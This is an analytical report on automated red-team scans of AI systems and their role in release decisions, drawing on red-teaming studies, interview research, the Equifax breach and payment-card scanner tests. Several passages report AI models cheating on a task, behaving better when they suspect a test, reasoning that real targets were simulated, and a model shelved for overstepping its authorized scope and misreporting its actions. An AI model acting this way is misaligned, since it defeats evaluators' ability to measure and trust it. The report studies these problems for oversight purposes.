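A scan's results apply to the version tested, which the supplier can change through no fault of the customer. Anthropic's Claude Fable models, for example, have filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, the filters in Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in Fable 5.1.

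Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, and fewer blocks may mean fewer false alarms. But a company that scanned its chatbot on Fable 5.1 can't confirm this from its old score. When the filters block a request, a different Claude model answers it, so the chatbot's behavior also depends on models that the company may never have tested.

The customer's own changes can matter more. If the email assistant gains permission to delete files, the possible damage grows, though its chat replies and attack success rate may stay the same. People also invent new attacks and find new uses for a product. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, and that operators need to keep monitoring afterwards.

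Rerunning the scan after each change leaves less untested, but only if someone knows that something has changed and the scan covers the part that changed.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that a system responds to an attack in a scan as it would to the same attack from a real attacker. If the model detects signs of a test and behaves better as a result, the scan measures how it behaves in tests. Running more attacks doesn't help, because they all have the same defect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

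Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a strong example. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, it considered whether it was being evaluated, though it did not necessarily conclude that it was. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure, citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of test awareness. In 43% of its audit transcripts, it found signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

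A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a task that offered an easy way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

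Suppose a model has those two rates, 7% when it recognizes a test and 34% otherwise, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. Testers would measure a rate of about 10%, while the rate in real use could be 34%.

Believing that a test is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the AISI incident the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes the setting is simulated. Test failures therefore still count, and the difficulty is mainly in interpreting a test with no failures. Even experts with full access to the logs can disagree about why a model behaved well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts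 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation.

Much of this evidence comes from tests of agents on long tasks, so applying it to prompt scanners is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because many of the prompts in scanners' libraries are public and look nothing like ordinary requests.

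### How instructions change what testers find

Human and automated testers both need instructions on what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much those instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others defined each category of harm in detail.

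The experiment started with instructions that five organizations, including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set to ask for one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that kind of harm, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest also asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

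This produced 45 sets of instructions. One AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them against five models whose weights anyone can download. An LLM judge scored the 20,812 usable replies from the resulting 22,500 attacks.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / in most detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
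| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some of these average differences are small, but individual models can show larger ones. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked broadly for physical harm and 5.1% when they specified loss of life. A team using the second set of instructions would have reported a rate less than half as high. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's safety training, which blocks explicit requests about severe harm more reliably than vaguer ones.

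The results for examples and definitions are less reliable. Each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The result for level of detail is more reliable because the researchers assigned it themselves. They also repeated the experiment with a leading proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same patterns.

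Feffer and colleagues also found that switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Neither factor is precise, because the comparison covered only three kinds of harm and five models. The comparison is also better evidence about the choice of subject than about wording, since a model may be weaker on some harms than on others.

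The paper concludes that coverage "is a design decision rather than a discovery". Its experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different weaknesses they exposed, so this conclusion rests partly on logic. An exercise can't show that a system is free of a harm nobody asked the testers to look for. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that finding no risks through red teaming doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it runs and whether the model can use tools.

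Automation doesn't take this decision away from people, as CSET (2024) concluded after that year's DEF CON hacker conference.

### Human testing has gaps too

Scanners should be compared with real human teams, which also miss things. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI red teaming is in English, and that most employees who do it have limited knowledge of other cultures, languages, history, law or ethics. Reading harmful material for days can also affect their health and productivity. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks, and the instructions often barred participants from certain actions. Real attackers don't have these restrictions, and some have more time.

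People and software also tend to test for different things. The AISI experts needed only one way past a system's defenses and could spend hours looking for it, and they found one in every system they tested. In Scale AI's test, the two best models each produced violations on less than 1% of 1,849 prepared prompts. A low score and a successful break-in can both be genuine, because the score averages over many prepared attempts, while an expert keeps changing the attack until one works. The two groups tested different models, so the results don't show that people are better testers.

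Software can search much more material than people can, but it can still miss some. Anthropic's investigation of the four hacking incidents began with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, and Anthropic noticed the omission only when it was gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

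Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to do that review. The first search had failed because, however carefully the software examined the transcripts it had, it could not find an incident in a set it had never opened. Anthropic was searching logs, not attacking a system, but the same limit applies to scans.

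## How do scan results shape the decision to release?

The person who approves an AI product usually sees a summary of its tests, not the product's replies. People and software reduce thousands of replies to that summary in several steps, and each step discards something that could matter. The direct evidence on this process comes from AI testing rather than code scanning. Most of it consists of interviews, which provide much more information about the testers than about the managers who read their reports.

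### From a transcript to a signature

Suppose a bank scans a new customer-service chatbot with 1,000 attacks and gets these results.

| What the attacks try to get | Attacks | Judged successful | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Help with crimes | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| False claims about the bank's products | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Other customers' data | 100 | 25 | 25% |
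| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

In one transcript, the attacker pretends to be a customer's husband and gets her home address in the third message. The judge labels this a success, the same label it gives to a reply that contains a mild insult. The label doesn't show how much harm a reply could do or how easy the attack was.

The category rates also don't show how many different tricks worked. A rate of 25% for customer data could mean that 25 different tricks worked, or that one trick worked 25 times and a single repair would stop it.

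Combining the categories requires weights, and nobody may have chosen them deliberately. In the overall rate of 8%, offensive language counts four times as much as customer data, only because the scan contains four times as many attacks of that kind. If the categories counted equally, the overall rate would be about 12%. Neither figure is correct until somebody decides how bad a leaked address is compared with an insult.

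A release gate turns the attack success rate into a yes or no. If the bank requires a rate below 5%, 4.9% and 0.1% both become "pass", and the result no longer shows the margin of error. With 1,000 attacks, 49 successes would be a pass and 50 a fail, so the judge's verdict on a single reply can decide the outcome.

Finally, an executive signs off on the whole product, including uses that the scan never tested. Dreadnode keeps the full exchange behind every finding, so an executive who doubted the result could check the evidence, but a report marked "pass" gives executives little reason to doubt it.

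Large AI developers describe a less mechanical process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company promises not to deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and deciding what is sufficient takes more than a score. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so this approval process may have changed.

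*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares leading developers' policies. Nine of these policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but only xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on benchmark numbers to assess models. A fixed limit on the attack success rate is therefore cruder than most of these policies, but it is easier to automate, which makes it attractive to a firm that ships a new chatbot version every week.

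### Ways to pass a 5% gate

The bank's chatbot fails the gate at 8%. The table shows several ways for the team to get it released.

| What the team does | Successes | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs most of the data leaks and false claims | 39 | 1,000 | 3.9%, pass |
| Drops those two categories from the scan | 27 | 700 | 3.9%, pass |
| Adds 700 old attacks that the chatbot already resists | 80 | 1,700 | 4.7%, pass |
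| Raises the judge's cutoff for a success | 45 | 1,000 | 4.5%, pass |
| Relabels 31 findings as "partial" successes | 49 | 1,000 | 4.9%, pass |
| Records a risk acceptance | 80 | 1,000 | 8.0%, released as an exception |

Repairing the chatbot and dropping the two worst categories from the scan both produce the same 3.9%, but only the repair makes the chatbot safer. An executive who sees only the percentage can't tell which happened.

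A repair made in response to a scan may fix less than it appears to, because a chatbot that refuses the scan's own prompts may still comply with a paraphrase. The developers can check for this by holding back some attacks and trying them only after the repair.

The other changes could have honest reasons. Every team has to choose its attacks, because no scan can run them all. Dreadnode offers more than 260 harmful goals, 100 attack strategies and 600 ways of transforming a prompt, which makes over 15 million possible combinations. A team might reasonably drop attacks that make no sense for a bank. Raising the cutoff could correct for a judge that flags harmless replies, and some of the 31 relabeled findings may really have been partial successes.

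But a gate can bias even careful corrections. In the earlier example of a judge's mistakes, the dashboard showed 6% when the true rate was 5%, so the system should fail this gate. Suppose a reviewer reads its 60 findings and correctly removes the 20 false positives, but nobody looks for the ten successes the judge missed. The reported rate drops to 4% and the system passes.

Every correction was right, but they all lowered the number of failures. A team that has just failed a gate has a strong reason to look for false positives and none to look for missed attacks. To avoid this bias, the reviewer would also have to read a random sample of the replies that the judge didn't flag.

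A risk acceptance is a formal decision to leave a known problem unfixed. Unlike the other ways of passing without a repair, it keeps the 8% on the record. A useful one states the worst harm the problem could plausibly cause, along with the reason, name and review date. It can also set conditions. For example, the bank might open the chatbot only to its own staff for a month, with access to customer accounts turned off. That would remove the most serious danger and still let the team learn from the trial.

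The executive accepts the risk without asking customers, who would suffer much of the harm if their addresses leaked. These exceptions can also become routine. If a company releases most of its products this way, its gate blocks few of them.

### When the score becomes a target

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet a target for it. Before the bank makes release depend on the attack success rate, a lower rate is some evidence of a safer chatbot, because the team has little reason to lower it in any other way. Once release depends on the rate, the team has a reason to find the quickest way to lower it, which might be to spend an hour editing the list of attacks rather than three weeks repairing the data leaks.

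A team can get a misleading pass by rerunning a scan, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose attacks on a system really succeed 6% of the time, each scan makes 300 independent attempts, and passing requires a measured success rate below 5%. About one scan in five will pass by chance, so a team that reruns the scan until it passes has a two-in-three chance of passing within five tries. Combining the results of all five scans would cut the chance of passing to about 4%.

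Rerunning a failed scan can be sensible, so the practice is hard to ban. A system with a true rate of 4% would fail the same gate about 22% of the time. Rerunning becomes a problem when people keep only the last result.

### Where the attacks and labels come from

The people who assemble a safety test decide much of what it measures, often long before a company uses it to decide on a release. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of hostile prompts. The researchers searched public collections of datasets and papers for candidates and invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most popular.

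Fifteen of the study's 22 participants were PhD students. Only three came from industry, where the researchers had invited 16 people. The study is therefore much better evidence about how people build tests than about how companies use them.

Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually inherited someone else's definition of harm. They seldom questioned the categories. One participant took most of his prompts from the illegal activity category because he considered it the most important and straightforward, and he gave less space to fake news about celebrities. The choice is defensible, but a company that later uses his prompts may not know he made it.

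Participants also found flaws in well-known datasets. One said that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, were rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench test because he disagreed with the labels. Duplicated and removed prompts both affect a release gate. Twenty versions of one request count as 20 attacks, so a model that refuses that request gets credit 20 times. Removing prompts also changes the rate, even when the reason is good.

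Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-message attacks, although some warned that a model may refuse a request at first and give in later in the conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. One participant noted that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

The labels were also a problem. Participants used LLM judges mostly because of scale. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Another found that a judge could give the same prompt different scores, and warned that this makes thresholds hard to enforce. He thought misclassifications were rare, but a few are enough to change the result when a system's score is close to the threshold.

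### Red teams under pressure

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work to study what happens inside organizations for their paper *Organization Matters*. The first two interviews helped them refine their questions, so most of the counts in their results refer to the other 15 people. Of these, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two on government projects.

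The 17 participants had an average age of 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The researchers recruited people through social networks and asked them to suggest others. A small sample recruited this way can show what kinds of pressure exist, but not how common they are in China, let alone elsewhere.

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described tests after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. By then the company has already spent its money, and a finding that casts doubt on the basic design can mean weeks of extra work and a missed launch. Ren and colleagues call the result organizational resistance.

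One participant said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should "let the blue team win" (the blue team defends the system). His boss thought this would avoid trouble later. The same participant described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

A tester of weather-prediction software gave the most serious account. His team found a way into the system behind the AI and paused the sensors that supplied its data. They also generated fake disaster warnings, which managers at first considered using for social media promotion. The managers later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. According to the tester, the defenders could not fix the flaw. If his account is accurate, the organization responded to a bad result by ending the test.

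A third tester worked on an app for trying on makeup and clothes. At first its test results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Apple set these standards, so the product director couldn't relax them. That didn't improve the director's relations with the red team, and colleagues joked that the two were always on opposite sides.

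Other organizations tested only as much as regulators required. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant firm in AI safety, since regulators would probably punish only the worst. One expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous advice.

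Some teams took their duties more seriously. One team developing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counselor to talk to testers who showed signs of distress.

Familiarity with the developers also narrowed what testers tried. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the flaws that the training suggests, and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who told testers not to use attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them. Testers can use a scanner to check that assumption, since it can repeat hundreds of documented attacks with little effort.

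### Following the procedure without serving its purpose

Ren and colleagues explain some of these patterns with the idea of decoupling, which they take from the organizational researchers Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, as when a company requires a scan before every release and then ships an urgent update without one. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a company might scan every release of a chatbot with English prompts when most of its customers write in Spanish.

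An auditor can detect a missing scan by comparing the list of releases with the list of scans. The English-only scan is harder to catch because every record is in order. Someone has to ask whether the test suits the product, which the records don't show. Bromley and Powell's theory also predicts that when results are hard to evaluate, organizations add internal procedures and divert resources from their original goal. A company that responds to each incident with another dashboard would fit this pattern.

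Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Security practices in AI development*. They claim that red teaming has helped make AI companies' safety claims acceptable to the public and governments, although it can't guarantee that a model is safe. One of their reasons is an analogy with ordinary software, in which the number of paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion paths, so testers can run only a sample. Any conclusion about the untested paths depends on assumptions about how errors are distributed, and the sample can't fully check those assumptions. They also argue that red teaming can become "security theater", a display that calms people without protecting them.

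The paper is right that testing can't provide a guarantee, but a company can make a reasonable decision without one, as companies do with most other products, provided it knows roughly how strong its evidence is. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether red teaming reassured anyone more than it should have. Its description of security theater fits the keyword test in China well but fits the weather software poorly, because the testers there found a real flaw and their managers were far from reassured.

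### Do testers and managers believe the same score?

Of the 15 testers that Ren and colleagues counted, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. They described those tools as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One tester, who monitored a social media bot, said some harmful content needs human judgment to detect. The tools have changed since those interviews, and the study didn't test whether the complaints were fair.

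This finding complicates the claim that scanners create false confidence, because the people closest to the tools seem to trust them too little to rely on them. If false confidence arises, it is more likely among managers who receive a percentage without the tester's doubts about the judge or the attacks the scan left out.

Ren and colleagues found that testers distrust the tools, but they didn't measure what managers believe. Their sample included one product manager, and they asked about the work of testing. Most testers in these organizations didn't rely on the tools, so the tools are unlikely to have misled many managers there. The risk may be greater at a firm that buys a scanner but has no red team, because nobody on staff would know enough to distrust it.

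Neither interview study tested whether a score changes a manager's judgment of risk. The experiments on automation bias didn't involve release decisions, so applying their results to managers is an inference.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether summarized scan results cause false confidence. Researchers could take a system whose failures they already know and give managers the same results in different forms. One group would read 20 transcripts, another would see the rates by category, and a third would see only "4.9%, pass". Each manager would estimate the chance of a serious incident within a year and decide whether to release. If the third group gave much lower estimates than the others, that would be good evidence that the summary causes false confidence. If the groups gave similar estimates, the worry about dashboards would look exaggerated.

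### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that bad results can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. The model was due in October 2026 and meant for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model.

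Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, explains that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it reported its own actions honestly. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorized behavior. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

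OpenAI could have taken an easier way past the gate, such as calling the two evaluations unrepresentative or recording an exception, but in this case it did not. The example has limits, though. The tests examined how the model behaves while carrying out tasks, which is very different from a push-button scan with a library of prompts, and OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. Beaumont also notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as the industry faced new pressure over safety. Without the researchers' concerns and that pressure, the scores may not have been enough.

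Comparing a model with its predecessor instead of a fixed threshold avoids arguments over whether 5% is the right number, and it shows when a new model is worse. But each model only has to match the last one, so a company that started with a poor model could keep passing.

Two bad results were enough to justify holding the model back, even though good results on both would not have shown that it was safe. OpenAI seems to agree, since its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes alignment tests as one layer of protection alongside sandboxing, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring after release.

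### How a score can help a tester

Despite the distrust they found, Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help red teamers get their organizations to listen, because testers could present their findings in terms the organization already values. The tools they have in mind would automate part of the work and leave people to define the harms, adjust the inputs and choose the strategy.

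The suggestion is plausible, though the study didn't test it. A product director can easily ignore a 24-year-old tester who says the chatbot "feels unsafe", but it is harder to ignore 25 successful attempts out of 100 to get a customer's data, especially if the director can rerun the attacks. It also helps if the company set a release gate months earlier, because the tester doesn't have to argue for a delay that the rule already requires, and the director has to ask for an exception in writing.

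One participant's experience supports this. His red team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce. He used ChatGPT to write many versions of each example, and the whole team adopted the method. He said the red team eventually began to lead the exercises, which the blue team had led before. He had automated the tedious part of an attack he understood, and he didn't need to rely on anyone else's score.

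The same number can also be used to dismiss a tester's finding. Suppose the bank's scan passes at 3.9%, and a junior employee then manually finds a new way to extract a customer's address. A director who wants to launch on Monday can point to the pass and call the finding an isolated case. The gate protects the tester only if the bank has also decided in advance that a confirmed leak of customer data blocks the release, whatever the percentage.

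## Who is accountable when a scanned system fails?

Suppose the director launches the bank's chatbot on Monday, and a month later a stranger uses the junior employee's trick to get a customer's home address. Four parties might have to answer for the leak. The model's developer supplied a model that was vulnerable to the trick. The bank connected that model to customer records. The scanner's vendor sold a test that didn't include the trick. The director signed the release after hearing about the trick.

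Being accountable for a failure can mean paying compensation, losing a job or explaining a decision in public, and each may fall to a different person. There is little precedent for AI scans. Two well-documented cases, a data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax and an experiment on payment-card scanners, involve ordinary software, so any conclusions drawn from them about chatbots are inferences.

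### What a scan report proves

A scan report can prove which version of a scanner ran which tests on which version of a system, and what verdicts its judge reached. To prove even this, the bank would need the full log, the scanner's settings, the exact model and instructions it tested, and the judge's original verdicts, since reviewers may have relabeled findings later. If the log identifies the target only as "chatbot-test", the bank can't show that it scanned the version it released.

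If the records are good, the log helps to establish who should explain the failure. If the trick isn't in the log, the bank can show only that it tested other things, and someone has to explain why this one was left out. If the trick is in the log and the judge marked it as successful, the bank had evidence of the problem before the launch. If the judge marked it as unsuccessful even though the reply contained the address, the tool made a mistake that a person could have caught by reading the reply.

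Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should adopt formal rules of engagement from conventional security testing. These are written terms, set before a test, on what the testers may attack and how. The researchers say such rules promote mutual accountability. If the bank's terms had put the customer database off limits, for example, there would at least be a record of who excluded it and when.

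### What the vendor answers for

The vendor of a free scanner accepts almost no liability if it fails. Of the ten open-source tools that Agent Security Index lists, five use the Apache 2.0 license, four the MIT license and one the GPL. All three licenses provide the software without a warranty and disclaim liability for damage, as far as the law allows. A bank that relied on garak or PyRIT would therefore be unlikely to recover its losses from NVIDIA or Microsoft, which is reasonable since it paid them nothing.

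Business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about what the customer has paid. Under such a cap, a company that spent $3,000 a year on scans could recover about $3,000 after a breach that cost it millions.

Contracts can also protect a vendor's reputation. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested commercial scanners but withheld the products' names, partly because some vendors strictly forbid customers to publish benchmark results. A vendor with such terms may avoid both paying for what its scanner misses and losing customers over it.

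### Three clean scans at Equifax

In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free component for building web applications, after its developers had released a patch.

The US government warned Equifax about the Struts flaw on March 8. The next day, the company's security team emailed more than 400 employees, telling them to install the patch within 48 hours. The team also scanned for vulnerable copies of Struts and found none. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, an account of an investigation by the Republican staff of a House committee, the scan ran on the server's root directory, while Struts was listed in a subdirectory. On March 15, two days after attackers had broken in, the team used another tool to scan 958 internet-facing systems twice and again found nothing.

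Equifax had three clean scan results while one of its servers was vulnerable. A report of those scans would have accurately listed the tests that ran, but it would have been worthless as evidence that the company had no vulnerable copies of Struts.

A good inventory might have exposed the mistake, because someone could have compared the scan's output with a list of the systems that used Struts. Equifax had no such list, only separate, incomplete ones kept by its security and IT departments. The company was surprised to learn after the breach that the affected system used Struts. That system handled consumers' disputes about their credit reports, and parts of it dated from the 1980s.

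The flaw stayed open for 145 days. A device meant to inspect encrypted traffic to the system could not, because its security certificate had expired. When staff installed a new certificate in late July, they spotted a suspicious request almost immediately.

### Who answered for the breach

Equifax bore the largest cost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, and other regulators sued the company. The FTC (2019) announced a settlement of at least $575 million, including $300 million for consumers, $175 million for states and territories, and a $100 million penalty. Equifax settled without admitting fault.

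Several people lost their jobs after the Equifax breach. Equifax (2017) announced on September 15 that its chief information officer and chief security officer were retiring, and the chief executive soon followed. In October the company fired Graeme Payne, the senior vice-president in charge of the breached system, for not forwarding the March email about the patch. He was one of 430 people who received it, and he testified that the patching policy did not require him to forward it. The House staff called his dismissal a "public relations-motivated maneuver", according to IT World Canada.

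Equifax's policy required every application to have a business owner, a system owner and an application owner. The company had named none of them for this system, and the House staff could not work out who in the IT department should have installed the patch. When nobody has been made responsible for a risk, the company can choose whom to blame for a failure, and it may not choose the people who could have prevented it.

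Regulators blamed Equifax rather than the scanner's maker. The FTC wrote that there is "nothing inherently wrong with using an automated vulnerability scan", but faulted Equifax for setting it up badly. The misconfigured scan was one of six failures that the agency listed as examples. Others included storing administrators' passwords in plain text and leaving the network undivided, so that attackers who got into one system could reach dozens of unrelated databases. The settlement therefore doesn't show how much a company would owe for a bad scan alone.

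The order that came with the settlement requires much more assurance than a scan report alone could provide. Equifax's board must certify every year that the company is complying, and an outside assessor must examine the security program every two years. The assessor must specify the evidence for its conclusions, take its own samples, interview employees and review documents.

### Certificates for a shop full of holes

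Companies that take card payments have to follow a security standard set by an industry council. Nearly all must pass a quarterly scan, and the council keeps a list of approved scanning vendors. Rahaman and colleagues tested how reliable a pass is by building an online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the standard required merchants to fix 26 of those.

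The researchers then acted like a merchant who wants a certificate for as little work as possible. They ordered a scan, made only the fixes the scanner required, and scanned again until the shop passed. They did this with six scanners, two of which (numbers 1 and 4) used the same technology and gave the same results.

| Scanner | Approved vendor? | Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
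|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that was still unsafe. Even the best one left seven flaws that the standard required the merchant to fix, including login forms that let an attacker insert database commands. None detected that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection. The most expensive scanner performed no better than one that cost a sixth as much.

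Some of these flaws remained because the scanners missed them, which is partly excusable because a scanner has to avoid damaging a live shop. Certifying a shop after finding a serious flaw is harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but only two required the researchers to fix it. The other four listed it as minor, although the council's guidelines call for an automatic failure.

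This test covered only one artificial shop and a small sample of vendors. Rahaman and colleagues also ran gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. The most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether someone had altered them. The researchers assumed, reasonably, that most of these sites had passed their scans, but they couldn't confirm it.

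The paper suggests that vendors have a motive to be lenient, because merchants choose and pay them and a strict vendor risks losing customers to an easier one. The council can warn lenient vendors or remove them from its list, and it told the researchers that it does so routinely. It also keeps changing its approval test so that vendors can't learn the answers. AI scanners seem to have no equivalent council.

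A certificate doesn't move responsibility to the vendor. If a merchant's failure to meet the standard leads to a breach, the card companies may fine the merchant. Smaller merchants pass the scan and fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and most never have an on-site audit. The longest version of the questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. For the rest, the bank that handles the merchant's payments mostly has to trust the merchant's answers.

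### Evidence of care, and evidence of knowledge

A dashboard with a long history of scans can help a company show that it was careful, but it also shows what the company knew and when.

In the bank's first scan, 25 of 100 attempts to get customer data succeeded. If the bank then made the chatbot require a login before looking up an address, and the same attacks failed when repeated, the two dated results are good evidence of care. If the bank launched the chatbot unchanged, a customer's lawyer could use the first result to argue that the bank had measured the danger and ignored it. A recorded risk acceptance proves that the director knew of the danger, but it can also show that she had a reason for accepting it and limited the damage.

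Equifax's own records included warnings about its security. According to IT World Canada, a 2015 internal audit found that the company relied on an "honour system" for installing patches, and that an attacker who took over certain servers could move anywhere in the global network. A January 2017 entry in the company's list of known weaknesses noted that monitoring devices were missing certificates, which limited the company's ability to see attacks. JD Supra's summary of the allegations includes critical and high-risk flaws that Equifax left unpatched for months, and concludes that "internal warnings went unheeded". The case settled, so no court decided how much weight those warnings deserved.

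The Equifax case suggests that a company can't avoid blame by scanning less or writing less down. Equifax did not know that this server was vulnerable, and regulators counted its failure to find out as one of the violations. Payne and the chief security officer also did not know that the network was undivided, even though the audit had recorded it, and their ignorance did not protect the company or their jobs.

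A rule that held operators liable just for knowing about a flaw would be unworkable for AI systems. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas ordinary software flaws can often be repaired with a small change to the code. A thorough scan of a chatbot will usually find something that its operator can't fully remove. If every such finding made the operator liable, operators would be legally safest running a weak scan.

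A fairer test would be whether the operator responded sensibly to what it knew. Sinha and colleagues recommend adding layers of protection around the model, documenting remedies other than a patch, and recording a general weakness separately from the specific attacks that exploit it. The bank can close the finding that a stranger can get an address by claiming to be the customer's husband, because a login check outside the model stops that attack whatever the model outputs. It may never be able to close the more general finding that a persuasive stranger can talk the model into things.

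### What four AI laws require

Lawmakers have begun to require safety measures from the largest AI developers. The table covers four laws. The details for New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and those for Illinois from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties that bear on testing | Would an automated scan alone be enough? |
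|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | No, though it could be the only test a developer runs |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, since a scan does neither |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | No, since a developer's own scan is not independent |
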